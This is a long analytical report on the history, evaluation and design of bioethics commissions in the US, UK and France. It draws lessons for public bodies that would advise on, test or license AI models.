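# What bioethics commissions achieved and failed at, as a template for AI oversight bodies

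## What bioethics commissions are and which ones are compared

A bioethics commission is a publicly appointed body, usually temporary, that studies ethical questions in medicine and biology and recommends policy. Its members are typically a dozen or so physicians, scientists, lawyers, philosophers and theologians, supported by a staff. They take evidence, debate, and publish reports on matters such as experiments on human subjects, the definition of death, cloning, or the care of dying patients. Congress created the first US commission in 1974. By 1993, at least 27 governments had set up a national commission of some type or had legislation pending to do so, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993).

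The Office, a research agency of Congress, wrote that study because three senators wanted to know why earlier commissions had succeeded or failed before Congress created another. Some commission reports became federal regulations or state laws, officials ignored others, and one commission expired without publishing anything. People who design public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar reason to study these commissions.

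### Four kinds of body

Public bodies that deal with medical ethics differ mainly in how long they last and what they can forbid. The US President's Commission, which studied ethical problems in medical care and research, is a typical bioethics commission. Congress authorised it in 1978, and its eleven members began meeting in January 1980. It published reports on the definition of death, life-sustaining treatment, genetic engineering and other subjects before it expired in March 1983. It could not order a hospital or a legislature to do anything. Capron (2017), who had directed the commission's staff, wrote in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission* that persuasion is the only true power such a body has.

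A standing council is a permanent national ethics body with no fixed end date. The best-known example is France's Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), which the French president created by decree in February 1983. New members replace old ones as their terms end, so the council is already in place when a new question arises. In 1993 the CCNE had 41 members, met in closed session, and took questions from the government, the presidents of the two houses of parliament and public research institutions. Its opinions are not binding. The encyclopedia article *Bioethics Committees and Commissions* says the CCNE can also review research protocols, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, local committees do this work. Those committees are independent of the CCNE and have been under national regulation since 1990. This report therefore classifies the CCNE as an adviser.

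An institutional review board (IRB) is a local committee that must approve a study on human subjects before it starts. If researchers at a university hospital want to use federal money to test an experimental drug on patients, they send the board their plan and consent form, and they cannot enrol anyone until the board agrees. The board rules on one study at a time and does not make national policy.

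A regulator has legal power to permit, refuse, inspect or punish. For example, a UK clinic needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to offer in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the fertilisation of an egg outside the body.

Commissions do not always fit one kind, because what they can stop depends on the rules around them as much as on their name. The US Ethics Advisory Board, which worked inside the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) at the end of the 1970s, had the title and membership of an advisory body. But federal rules barred the department from funding any IVF research until the Board had reviewed the application and given its opinion on the ethics. Scientists who depended on federal grants therefore could not proceed without the Board, though private clinics could. The department closed the Board in 1980 but left the rule in force, which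 cut off federal funding for IVF research.

### How the first commission arose

In December 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant. Early the next year Walter Mondale, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, proposed a national commission to study the legal, social and ethical implications of medical research. A Senate subcommittee held hearings on the proposal in March and early April 1968.

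Several eminent witnesses opposed a commission. Barnard told the senators that South African transplant teams, which included senior doctors from many specialties, already amounted to one. According to Time magazine, he said that a commission to control American doctors "would be an insult to your doctors". He added that American surgeons working under one would within a few years fall too far behind him ever to catch up. Senator Abraham Ribicoff was uneasy about letting doctors alone decide on very costly operations that the public paid for. Barnard replied that the public also pays for wars, and generals make the decisions. Owen Wangensteen, a retired surgeon who had taught Barnard at Minnesota, argued that a commission was unnecessary because researchers with federal grants already needed advance approval from supervisory committees.

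Part of this opposition came from confusing a study commission with a national review board. Mondale wanted a study, but some surgeons, according to Time, imagined a commission that would rule on each transplant and certify the donor's death before the team could begin.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg objected more carefully. In his testimony on 8 March (Lederberg, 1968, *Hearings on the human impact of advance in biological science*), he opposed giving a commission one year to prescribe "the biological policy of the human species". He would have supported a commission that recommended procedures for reaching decisions and ways to educate the public. He also pointed out that the resolution asked the same people to study both the efficiency and the ethics of health research, which he thought called for different members. He wholeheartedly supported a narrower bill from Senator Henry Jackson,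 on artificial organs and transplants, because its objective was concrete. When he returned on 28 March, he complained that critics had cast him as an opponent of inquiry.

According to Brian and Cook‐Deegan (2017), in *What's the Use?*, the Stanford biochemist Arthur Kornberg shared Barnard's fear that moralisers would use a commission to obstruct research, but James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, thought that decisions about new biological technologies required public deliberation. Mondale tried again in 1971 with a bill for a National Advisory Commission on Health Science and Society. *Ethical Existential Developments in Contemporaneous American Medicine* treats that bill as evidence that concern about such questions had spread beyond doctors and academics. The House of Representatives never took up Mondale's proposals.

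The scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study prompted action that the hearings had not. The anaesthetist Henry Beecher had published an article on unethical clinical research in a leading medical journal in 1966, but no immediate action followed. Then, in July 1972, newspapers reported that the US Public Health Service had since 1932 been following about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, more than 400 of whom had syphilis. The Service recruited them by promising free treatment, food and burial. Doctors at first gave the men the standard mercury and arsenic compounds when these were available. By 1945 penicillin was clearly the preferred drug, but doctors withheld it long afterwards. The Service also told draft boards not to induct the men, so that the Army would not treat them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, officials later gave Congress the excuse that curing the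 subjects would have made it impossible to follow the disease's long-term effects.

Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, trace much of the first commission's assignment to hearings on human experimentation that Senator Edward Kennedy held from February to July 1973. Kennedy asked whether the country could tolerate "a system where the individual physician is the sole determinant" of an experimental procedure's safety. Jay Katz, a witness, warned that doctors were increasingly labelling experiments as therapy because the existing guidelines did not cover therapy.

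President Nixon signed the National Research Act into law on 12 July 1974. (Brian and Cook‐Deegan credit President Ford, who took office four weeks later.) The Act created a commission on the protection of human subjects in research, called the National Commission, with eleven members, exactly five of whom had experience of research on human subjects. It also required the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) to answer the commission's recommendations publicly and give reasons for rejecting any of them (a "duty to respond"). Every institution that applied for a federal health research grant involving human subjects had to have an institutional review board (IRB) under the same Act.

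HEW had already convened its own panel on the Tuskegee study. Capron infers from the creation of a second body that legislators did not trust the department to handle the matter internally and wanted a public examination of research ethics well beyond this one case. Congress let the National Commission oversee research but not ordinary medical practice. Robert Cooke, a member, told colleagues that if Congress had included both, organised medicine would have protested and "this Commission never would have been born".

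One section of the act kept Mondale's original idea by ordering a study of the implications of advances in biomedical research and technology. The commissioners handed most of the work to a contractor. Brian and Cook‐Deegan call the resulting 568-page report barely coherent, and few people know it exists. The National Commission is known instead for its work on the ethics of research with human subjects, above all the Belmont Report, a short statement of ethical principles for such research.

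### The bodies compared

The table covers seven US bodies with a broad remit, two British bodies and the French council. The dates show when each body operated, which sometimes differs from the date of its founding law or order.

| Body | Dates | Creator | Type of power | Best-known product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission (US) | 1974–78 | Congress | Advice, with a duty to respond | Belmont Report (1978) |
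| Ethics Advisory Board (US) | 1978–80 | HEW | Advice, compulsory before federal funding of IVF research | Report on IVF (1979) |
| President's Commission (US) | 1980–83 | Congress | Advice, with a duty to respond | *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983) |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee (US) | 1988–89 | Congress | Advice to Congress | None |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission, NBAC (US) | 1996–2001 | President Clinton | Advice | *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) |
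| President's Council on Bioethics (US) | 2001–09 | President George W. Bush | Advice | *Beyond Therapy* (2003), on human enhancement |
| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues (US) | 2010–16 | President Obama | Advice | *"Ethically Impossible"* (2011), on US experiments in Guatemala in the 1940s |
| Warnock Committee (UK) | 1982–84 | UK government | Advice | Warnock Report (1984), on assisted reproduction and embryo research |
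| HFEA (UK) | 1991– | Parliament | Licensing and inspection | Licences for fertility clinics and embryo research |
| CCNE (France) | 1983– | President of France | Advice, with no end date | More than 120 opinions by 2017 |

Published dates for several of these bodies conflict. Brian and Cook‐Deegan give 1974 to 1979 for the Ethics Advisory Board, while the Office of Technology Assessment gives 1978 to 1980. The founding documents, which the Office reprints, rule out a 1974 start. The regulation that provided for such a board dates from August 1975, and the HEW Secretary approved its first charter on 27 December 1976. The Board did not come into being until 1978.

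The Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee took even longer to start work. Congress authorised it in 1985, but it first met in September 1988, less than a week before it was due to expire. An extension carried it to September 1989, though Capron gives 1990 as the year it ended. President Obama signed the order creating his commission in November 2009. Its full membership was in place the following spring, and it last met in August 2016.

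Writers also disagree on how many US commissions there have been. Wolf, Charo and colleagues count five major ones in *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*. Capron lists seven, including a committee on Cold War radiation experiments, and Brian and Cook‐Deegan reach nine by adding the Ethics Advisory Board and a panel on embryo research. The count depends on whether a writer includes single-topic bodies and bodies that failed.

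The table has no row for a general national commission in Britain because the government rejected proposals for one and preferred separate committees on separate subjects. In 1991 a charity, the Nuffield Foundation, set up a private council instead, which the government welcomed. West Germany likewise relied on temporary commissions, some drawn from ministries and some set up by parliament. One, led by the president of the constitutional court, issued a report on IVF and gene therapy in 1985 that led the justice ministry to introduce an embryo protection law.

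### Three jobs for an AI oversight body

Designers of AI oversight look at these bodies because governments faced a similar problem earlier in medicine. The people who best understood heart transplants or gene splicing were also the people whose work a rule would restrict, and the public disagreed about values as well as facts. Governments tried several arrangements over five decades, and the results are on record. The two subjects overlap directly in one area, the use of AI in medical practice, which Wolf and colleagues wanted a new US commission partly to examine. No earlier commission had addressed it.

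The comparison is useful only if it distinguishes three jobs that a government might give an AI body. An adviser studies a question and recommends policy. A tester runs AI models, before or after their release, to measure what they can do and how they fail. The third kind of body has the legal power to permit or refuse a model's release. Testing and permission are most needed for frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability when released.

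Bioethics commissions and standing councils offer evidence about advising, while the HFEA and IRBs offer evidence about granting permission. Testing has no close counterpart among the advisory bodies in the table. The National Research Act entitled the National Commission to information from any federal department but not from private companies, and a tester of frontier models depends on access to systems that companies own. A government can also combine advising with permission, as the US did when it required an opinion from the Ethics Advisory Board before federal money could fund IVF research. A rule that no company may release a model until an advisory panel has reported on it would work the same way, and would raise the same question of what happens to applicants if the panel ceases to exist.

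## How the influence of commissions has been measured

Few people have systematically studied what bioethics commissions changed, which a government needs to know if it wants to copy them for AI. The Office of Technology Assessment judged commissions partly by the prevailing opinion among its own advisers and study participants, according to *Society's Choices* (1995), a committee study from the Institute of Medicine, a private body that advises the US government on health. The Office also considered whether the commissions' recommendations had prompted legislation.

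The Institute's committee wanted firmer evidence and asked Bradford Gray of Yale University for a paper on the National Commission and the President's Commission, which most observers regarded as successes. In *Bioethics Commissions*, Gray (1995) counted citations to their reports and surveyed the people who produced them.

### Four meanings of success

Gray asked former members and staff in what sense a report had succeeded, and their answers fell into four groups. Some praised the report itself for its clarity, data or argument. Others pointed to its effect on later debate, including academic bioethics. The third group concerned the behaviour of researchers, doctors and hospitals, and the fourth concerned statutes, court decisions and regulations.

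A report can do well in one of these ways and badly in another. In *Defining Death* (1981), the President's Commission proposed a legal definition of death that covered patients whose brains had stopped functioning while machines kept their other organs going. Most states had adopted it by 1993, but some of the commission's former staff told Gray that the reasoning was incoherent in places and that the director had suppressed their dissent. Respondents admired the ethical analysis in *Compensating for Research Injuries* (1982) but counted the report a failure, because its only purpose was to change policy and the Department of Health and Human Services did not adopt its recommendations. *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), on informed consent, did well with lawyers, but most respondents thought it had done little or nothing to change how doctors treat patients.

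Commissions may also struggle to write reports that satisfy philosophers. In *Public Practices and Personal Perspectives*, Kaebnick (2017) recalls John Arras, a member of President Obama's commission, remarking that such a body can hardly avoid "paint-by-numbers ethics". Kaebnick takes this to mean listing general, fairly uncontroversial moral positions to support mostly procedural recommendations.

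Judgments of a commission's success also depend on who makes them and when. The Institute of Medicine acknowledged that people who wanted to stop embryo research could regard the closing of the Ethics Advisory Board in 1980 as a success, though the Institute's own committee thought the closure had left a critical need unmet. Gray's example of a slow success is a commission on the cost of medical care. It had no effect on legislation in the early 1930s, but sixty years later its final report was still in print and health policy experts still discussed it.

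The Institute's committee drew up its own criteria but found that it could not apply them as a checklist because some of them conflict. For example, it favoured open meetings but conceded that closed ones may help members trust each other and agree, as in New York State's Task Force on Life and the Law. The committee still believed that people who study a particular body closely can often agree on whether it succeeded.

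### Gray's citation counts

In April and May 1993 Gray searched the main electronic databases of the time for references to each commission's ten reports. He used Lexis for court cases, law reviews and the Federal Register, where US agencies publish proposed and final regulations, and both Lexis and Medline for medical journals. The table shows his counts for the President's Commission, along with how many of the 14 respondents to his survey credited each report with a "critical impact on public policy" and how many described it as collecting dust.

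| Report of the President's Commission | Court cases | Federal Register | Medical journals | Law reviews | Critical policy impact | Collecting dust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* | 36 | 5 | 105 | 71 | 12 | 0 |
| *Defining Death* | 7 | 0 | 50 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| *Making Health Care Decisions* | 7 | 3 | 34 | 31 | 6 | 1 |
| *Securing Access to Health Care* | 0 | 0 | 21 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
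| *Splicing Life* (genetic engineering) | 0 | 11 | 0 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| *Screening and Counseling for Genetic Conditions* | 1 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| *Protecting Human Subjects* | 0 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| *Compensating for Research Injuries* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| *Implementing Human Research Regulations* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| *Whistleblowing in Biomedical Research* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

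(Gray prints 105 medical citations for *Deciding to Forego*, although his figures for the two periods add up to 102.)

Within about three years, the same commission produced one report with 41 citations in courts and regulations, and three reports with none. The report with 41 citations, *Deciding to Forego*, dealt with when patients and families may refuse treatment that keeps someone alive. Three of its court citations came from the Supreme Court. It also received about 40 per cent of the citations in law reviews and a slightly larger share of those in medical journals.

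The National Commission's counts are much lower. Courts and the Federal Register together cited it 25 times (Gray's printed total is 23), and only two of those citations were to the Belmont Report. But this comparison is unfair, as Gray warned. Lexis coverage began in 1981, three years after the commission's last report, when agencies had already done much of the work of turning its recommendations into regulations. The news database began five years after the commission did. Only the National Library of Medicine's bibliography of bioethics allowed a comparison between the two commissions, with 234 entries for the National Commission and 214 for its successor.

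The Medline search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed articles that discussed a report only in the body text. Gray did not search state legislation, where *Defining Death* had most of its effect.

Citations can also overstate influence. The same proposed regulation may appear in the Federal Register several times and never take effect. Six of the National Commission's 11 court citations come from lawsuits over the swine flu vaccine and have nothing to do with any of its reports. In 1976 Congress required the Centers for Disease Control to consult the commission about informed consent for the vaccine, and the commission sent a letter of advice. People who believed that the vaccine had injured them later mentioned the consultation, though not the letter, in their lawsuits. These citations show very little about whether the commission's ideas persuaded any judge.

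### What former members and staff thought

Gray sent out his questionnaire in the spring of 1993. Six of the National Commission's nine living members returned it, along with six of seven former staff. For the President's Commission, nine of 12 staff replied, but only five of 18 members did. Gray saw the members' poor response as a sign that the staff had felt more ownership of that commission's work. It also means his results for the President's Commission mostly reflect the opinions of the staff, who drafted the reports.

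The respondents for the National Commission regarded four of its ten reports as successes: the Belmont Report and those on fetal research, research involving children, and institutional review boards. Eleven of the 12 said the fetal research report had a critical impact on policy, and all 12 thought the Belmont Report had significantly influenced bioethics. Some were uneasy about the extent of Belmont's influence, and one complained that the report's three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) had become a "mantra".

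Gray classed three more reports as mixed, for different reasons. Respondents still thought the recommendations on people institutionalised as "mentally infirm" were sound, but the department had never put them into regulations. Six respondents said the report on prisoners had affected policy, and none said it was collecting dust. But the effect they meant was the end of research involving prisoners, and they disagreed about whether that was good. Four respondents said the third report, on psychosurgery (brain operations intended to change behaviour or treat mental illness), had a critical impact on policy, while seven said it had been left on a shelf.

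The three failures dealt with public access to research proposals, ethical guidelines for the department's health services, and the implications of new biomedical technology. The last was the study the commission had largely handed to a contractor. Several respondents had trouble commenting on the failures because they had forgotten them.

Only *Deciding to Forego* was an unqualified success for the President's Commission. Of the 13 people who rated it, 12 called it very successful. Gray placed five reports in the middle and called the four at the bottom of the table dust collectors. He concluded that the National Commission had more clear successes but also more failures, though he doubted whether the difference was real. Different people had rated each commission, and the President's Commission had employed more academics, who may have judged its reports by scholarly standards.

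*Protecting Human Subjects* (1981) ranked high in citations but low in respondents' assessments of its influence. Its main recommendation was that all federal agencies use the same rules for research on human subjects. Over the following decade the government adopted this recommendation as the Common Rule, which most federal agencies that fund such research now follow. The report received 37 of the commission's 56 Federal Register citations, but only two respondents credited it with a critical impact on policy, while five said it was collecting dust. Gray suggests that the recommendation was too easy to agree on to interest people who cared about ethical dilemmas. Some respondents also could not tell this report from the commission's later one on the same subject.

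Responses about *Protecting Human Subjects* differed even between questions in the same survey. When Gray asked people to choose a rating for each report, one person rated this report very successful, six partly successful and only one unsuccessful, while six did not answer. The 37 citations are not a reliable measure either, because the Federal Register repeats itself so often. The best evidence that the report mattered is that it made a specific recommendation and a regulation with that content followed.

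Gray had worked on the National Commission's staff and had been a long-term consultant to its successor. He left his own ratings out of the data but wrote that his experience had no doubt influenced his interpretation, and that his methods were unlikely to bring out the most critical views. People who have spent years on a report have some reason to remember it as important. But these respondents dismissed seven of their 20 reports, so they were not simply praising their own work.

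The small number of respondents is a more serious weakness. Only 26 people responded, and many of them skipped questions, so two or three people could move a report from one category to another. The paper also has careless errors. Gray writes that three respondents judged the psychosurgery report at least partly successful, but his table shows five. His findings are probably reliable for reports at the extremes, where citations and opinions agree, and much less so for those in the middle.

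### RAND's study of the Clinton commission

RAND's *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (2003), by Elisa Eiseman, tracked responses to NBAC's recommendations rather than counting mentions. It covered responses from the president, Congress, government agencies, scientific societies and foundations, other countries and international organisations. This method can detect an agency guideline that follows a recommendation without citing it.

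NBAC had made 120 recommendations in six reports. The reports covered human cloning, embryonic stem cells, stored human biological materials, research on people whose mental disorders may affect their ability to make decisions, US-sponsored clinical trials in developing countries, and the system for protecting research participants. Congress had passed no legislation based on the recommendations. But agencies responsible for much of the federally funded research on human participants, above all the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had adopted several and issued research guidelines based on them.

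A count as low as "several" out of 120 doesn't necessarily show that a commission had little influence, because a raw count gives a small point of procedure the same weight as a major reform and favours commissions that make a few modest requests. RAND also published its study only two years after NBAC's charter expired in October 2001. A similar study of the President's Commission in 1985 would have missed most of the government's progress towards uniform research rules. Wolf and colleagues, writing about two decades after NBAC closed, credit its work with informing current policy on stored biological materials and on research in poor countries. They also cite RAND and the Institute of Medicine as having documented the influence of commissions. However, their paper argues for a new commission, and Capron, who co-wrote it, ran the staff of a former commission.

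RAND was not entirely independent of NBAC. A library catalogue lists Eiseman's study as prepared for the "National Bioethics Advisory Council", evidently a slip for NBAC. Eiseman had also written an earlier paper that NBAC commissioned for its cloning report (Eiseman, in *Views of Scientific Societies and Professional Associations on Human Nuclear Transfer Cloning*). These ties don't show that the findings are wrong, and the absence of legislation is not a flattering result, but the two most detailed evaluations of US commissions both came from people who had worked for the commissions they evaluated.

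### Later evaluations

President Obama's commission issued ten reports with more than a hundred recommendations, according to *President Obama's Bioethics Legacy* (Strand, 2016). The closest check on what happened to them is a 2012 scorecard from the Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, which tracked the administration's progress on a single report. In that report, from 2010, the commission made 18 recommendations on synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and biological parts, and suggested that the government carry them out within 18 months.

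The Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Biology Policy Gets Dismal Score Card* reported that the government had fulfilled none of the 18 recommendations when the scorecard appeared and had taken no action on seven. The group campaigns for tighter control of biotechnology and called the result embarrassing, but the Wilson Center (2016) itself reported that most were still unfulfilled after six years.

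The scorecard has some advantages over a survey of former colleagues. It began while officials could still act, it compared their progress with a deadline the commission had proposed, and readers could contribute information. The sponsors of an AI advisory panel could set one up cheaply on the day of the panel's first report. But a scorecard cannot show whether the recommendations were good, or whether the government would have taken the same steps without them. It also leaves out other kinds of influence. Wolf and colleagues, for example, credit the same commission with anticipating the problems of synthetic biology and with shaping federal investment in the BRAIN Initiative, a large neuroscience programme.

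*A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (2020) provides the broadest evidence on standing councils and similar bodies outside the United States. Köhler, Reis and Saxena contacted 146 national committees in early 2018, and 87 responded, from 84 countries. Twenty-one of the 87 had made no ethics recommendations to their governments in 2017. The median committee had issued two opinions, reports or recommendations and had contributed to one health-related law or regulation and one health policy. Thirty-one had neither issued a press release nor worked with broadcasters.

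These figures also come from insiders, who decided what counted as a contribution to a law. Committees with nothing to report may have been less likely to reply, in which case the figures overstate the committees' influence. But some of these committees mainly review research projects, so a low number of policy opinions does not mean they were idle.

Even better databases can track research use only if policymakers cite the work that informed them, which they do not always do. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* noted this limitation in two modern services that search policy documents and other sources for references to research. The paper found the results useful but did not try to establish how much each cited article had influenced the document that cited it.

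### What would have happened anyway

None of these evaluations can show what governments, courts and doctors would have done if the commission had never existed. The Institute of Medicine said only that gross abuse of research subjects seems to have become less common after the National Commission's reports, "whether or not due to" them. Other plausible causes are the Tuskegee scandal, which had frightened research institutions, and the Act that created the commission, which also required those institutions to have review boards.

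This problem is worst for the reports with the most impressive records. One of Gray's respondents praised *Deciding to Forego* because it had "crystallized the most progressive mainstream thinking". Another complained that in *Defining Death* the commission was determined to uphold "the emerging consensus", whether or not that consensus had a theoretical basis. If a consensus was already emerging, many states and courts would probably have reached similar rules without a commission, though later and with more variation. Respondents also credited *Defining Death* with accelerating uniformity among state laws, which is a more modest claim than that it changed the law, and easier to believe.

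Gray compared reports from the same commission. Each commission kept one chairman and one staff director, so the large differences in influence between its reports probably owe a good deal to their subjects. That inference is weaker for the President's Commission, where 21 people served in 11 seats and many staff worked only on particular reports. The comparison can only rank reports against each other. Estimating the effect of having a commission at all would require something like a similar dispute that no commission had examined, or a group of states that a report had not reached. Commissions also tend to receive questions that are already attracting attention, so a simple comparison with neglected questions would make them look more effective than they are. The counts could also understate a commission's influence, since a report that discouraged Congress from passing a bad law might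 not appear in any of them.

### Delay, political cover and agenda-setting

Brian and Cook-Deegan object to judging commissions only by their direct effect on policy. A commission can also, they argue, give policymakers time to think while tempers cool, set out the points on which people disagree, or take a position that a politician finds useful to reject. In 1994 an NIH panel on embryo research recommended that the government permit scientists, under certain conditions, to create human embryos for research. President Clinton rejected this recommendation within hours but adopted many of the others. The panel's members may have felt undermined, but Clinton could now present himself as more conservative than his own advisers while accepting much of their advice.

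These uses are real, and Gray had also noticed that politicians sometimes appoint a commission as a substitute for action when they must do something and cannot agree on what. But if these uses count as success, almost no commission can fail. A report that officials adopt has changed policy, one that they reject has given them political cover, and one that they ignore has delayed a decision. Delay may be valuable if people use it to settle the dispute or learn more about the technology, but someone has to show that they did. *Free the National Bioethics Commission*, in Issues in Science and Technology, made this criticism of NBAC and the President's Council. Both had held hearings, published reports and advised presidents, but the article questioned what value they could have had if the issues remained unresolved.

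Influence over which questions receive attention is easier to defend as a measure, because that influence could turn out to be bad. Schwartz (2017), in *A Broader Bioethics*, says only two commission reports indisputably transformed public policy, the Belmont Report and *Defining Death*. *Deciding to Forego*, which is far ahead in Gray's citation counts, is not one of them. But Schwartz thinks that citation counts don't capture how commissions signal which ethical problems are most pressing. For forty years the commissions wrote overwhelmingly about research on human subjects and new biotechnologies, and very little about the cost and quality of health care, mental health or disability. Academic bioethics has similar gaps, and Schwartz asks whether the commissions merely reflected them or helped to cause them.

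## Mandates, appointments and staff

Government officials chose many of the topics that Schwartz found too narrow. The laws and orders that created commissions also determined where each one was placed in government, who picked its members and how long they served. Gray's comparison of the National Commission with the President's Commission is the best evidence on how such choices affected the reports. Both commissions had eleven seats, a mix of professions set by law and a full-time staff led by a lawyer. Both issued ten reports, but they differed in most other respects.

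Gray gave respondents a list of factors and asked which ones had helped or hurt each report. The table adds up their answers across all ten reports, so one person could mention the same factor up to ten times.

| Factor | National Commission: helped | National Commission: hurt | President's Commission: helped | President's Commission: hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 31 | 13 | 14 | 27 |
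| Staff | 44 | 6 | 56 | 5 |
| Framing of the mandate | 25 | 9 | 19 | 9 |
| Place in government | 13 | 17 | 12 | 5 |

These figures are a rough guide at best. Most of the respondents for the President's Commission were former staff, so the 56 favourable mentions of its staff are largely self-assessment. Four former members made all 14 favourable mentions of the commission's membership.

### Core topics, orphans and self-chosen topics

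The National Research Act required the National Commission to report on research involving fetuses, children, prisoners and people institutionalised as mentally infirm. It also required reports on IRBs and on the basic principles of research ethics. The Act added four other subjects to these six core ones: psychosurgery, ethical guidelines for HEW's health services, public access to research proposals, and Mondale's study of new biomedical technology, which became the Special Study. Former members and staff counted four of the six core reports as successes, and none of the other four.

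Gray compares a bill that creates a commission to a Christmas tree on which legislators hang their pet projects. The officials who picked the National Commission's members seem to have considered only research on fetuses, children and the mentally infirm. None of their appointees had particular expertise or interest in the three subjects on which the commission failed. For the Special Study, the commission relied on a contractor's Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questions. The staff director and several commissioners doubted the method, and the contractor had little contact with the commission. The commissioners' own text fills only the first ten pages of the published volume.

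Gray uses the term "orphan" for a topic that nobody on the commission cares about. He adds that the officials who assigned the topic may have wanted a weak report, because handing an unwelcome subject to a commission is a painless way to deal with it.

Work on topics central to the commission's mandate could still have disappointing results, for reasons that more enthusiasm among the members would not have fixed. Drug companies and other federal agencies paid for most research on prisoners, so the rules the commission was advising on did not cover it. Congress had asked about mentally infirm people in institutions while the United States was moving such patients out of them.

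Congress gave the President's Commission a more varied mandate, which included informed consent, the definition of death, genetic testing, access to health care and privacy. It also let the commission study "any other appropriate matter" related to medicine or research. The commission used this clause to write its most successful report, *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment*, after work on *Defining Death* raised questions about the treatment of dying patients that Congress had not assigned. The commission never issued a separate report on privacy, although Congress had assigned that topic.

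Gray concludes that every topic needs a champion, an influential member or staffer who insists that the commission take it seriously, and that commissions can do excellent work on topics they choose themselves. The evidence for the second claim is thin. The commission also chose to study compensation for injured research subjects under the same clause, and that report was one of its failures. Members found the subject technical and doubted its importance, and few injuries came to light.

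Twelve respondents also said that outside interest had helped *Deciding to Forego*. All ten reports together received only 29 such mentions. The freedom to choose topics probably mattered because it let the commission respond to a demand that Congress had not foreseen.

Schwartz thinks writers on bioethics commissions have paid too much attention to the differences between commissions, especially between President Bush's council and the rest. In his view, the US commissions have had much the same structure, and their impact depends critically on the topics they study. Time is probably their scarcest resource, so studying one topic means leaving out another. Gray's results partly support Schwartz's view, since the same commission could produce both a landmark report and one that its own members had forgotten.

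NBAC and its two successors could choose their own topics, but they still wrote mostly about research and biotechnology. Schwartz attributes this partly to government requests. Each commission had to examine a new technology early on (cloning, stem cells and synthetic biology respectively), and urgent requests sometimes displaced a commission's own plans. An AI panel would probably face similar requests whenever a company released a striking new model, and might never get to slower-developing problems unless its mandate reserved time for them.

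### Independence from the agency under study

The National Commission was administratively part of NIH, which sponsored much of the research the commission had to examine. NIH appointed one of its own career officials, Charles Lowe, as executive director. Lowe hired the staff director and the rest of the staff, including two people who already worked for him, and took an active part in managing their work. People on the commission came to see a conflict between his position at NIH and their duty to judge NIH research independently. Within months the commissioners asked him to resign, and he did.

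Michael Yesley, a government lawyer whom Lowe had hired from the Department of Commerce as staff director, then ran the staff and made sure it did what the commissioners wanted. Gray's respondents remembered the episode as crucial in establishing the commission's independence. The commissioners could hardly have known that they would win. It may have helped that the Secretary of HEW, who was above NIH, had appointed them.

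Being located within NIH also caused problems for the commission. Some of its topics fell outside NIH's responsibilities. The National Institute of Mental Health, for example, was a more important funder of research on the mentally infirm. The commission also had to negotiate its budget within NIH, which could have used the money as leverage, although Gray reports no sign that it did.

The President's Commission was an independent agency, and its chairman chose the staff director. Congress authorised $5 million a year, but the commission still had to negotiate its budget with the White House budget office and Congress. It spent less than $4 million in total. Gray saw significant advantages in this arrangement. The table supports this view, since complaints about the commission's place in government outnumbered praise only at the National Commission. An AI panel housed in a department that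 promotes or buys AI would start with the National Commission's problem, and its members might not act as quickly.

Keeping commissions at a distance from government has drawbacks. Schwartz describes US commissions as usually having an "arms-length" relationship with the government, in which officials provide money and often request topics, then let the members deliberate as they like. Officials also ignore or reject the resulting advice fairly often. Advisers who worked with them daily might better understand the choices policymakers face, but would find it harder to stay independent and to convince others that they were independent.

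### Fixed and rotating membership

The National Research Act unusually required the commission's members to elect their own chair. At their first meeting they chose Kenneth Ryan, who headed obstetrics and gynaecology at Harvard Medical School and could speak with authority on the commission's core subjects. All the members served for the life of the commission except two who died and were not replaced.

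President Carter appointed the lawyer Morris Abram to chair the President's Commission, and people saw the appointment as thanks for Abram's help in Carter's election. Abram had received experimental treatment for a life-threatening disease, which gave him useful experience on some topics, but on most he was an informed layman. Gray thinks Ryan, the elected chair, worked better. With only one case of each kind, it is hard to tell whether the method of selection or the men themselves made the difference, since a president could have appointed Ryan and a commission could elect someone weak.

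The law gave members of the President's Commission terms of two, three or four years. It also barred federal employees, so two of the original eleven had to leave in the first year, and another member left in the second. Then Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election. As terms ran out, he replaced eight of the eleven members in 1982, when the commission had about a year left and staff had already done substantial work on its final reports. Only three members, including Abram, served from beginning to end. (These changes imply 22 members, but Gray counts 21.)

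*Securing Access to Health Care* (1983) suffered most. It argued that society has an obligation to make health care available, which differs from saying that each individual has a right to it. Many of the new members disagreed with the staff and the earlier commissioners on the subject, and some respondents said the newcomers had insisted on weaker language. Nine of the 14 respondents thought the commission's membership had hurt this report, and eight blamed White House politics.

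The same turnover did not ruin *Deciding to Forego*, which also appeared in 1983. Six respondents said the commission's membership had hurt it too, but it was more successful than any other report the commission wrote. Changing most of a commission's members seems to do the most damage when the topic already divides the political parties.

Gray advises giving a commission a fixed lifespan and a mandate, keeping the same members throughout, and appointing a new commission with a new mandate when that term ends. He points out that rotating members also tends to give more power to the staff, who stay while members come and go. But rotation has some benefits, because new members connect a commission to the government that will receive its reports, and they test whether a draft can persuade people who did not help write it. The original draft of *Securing Access* did not persuade Reagan's appointees,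 and his officials probably would not have acted on it.

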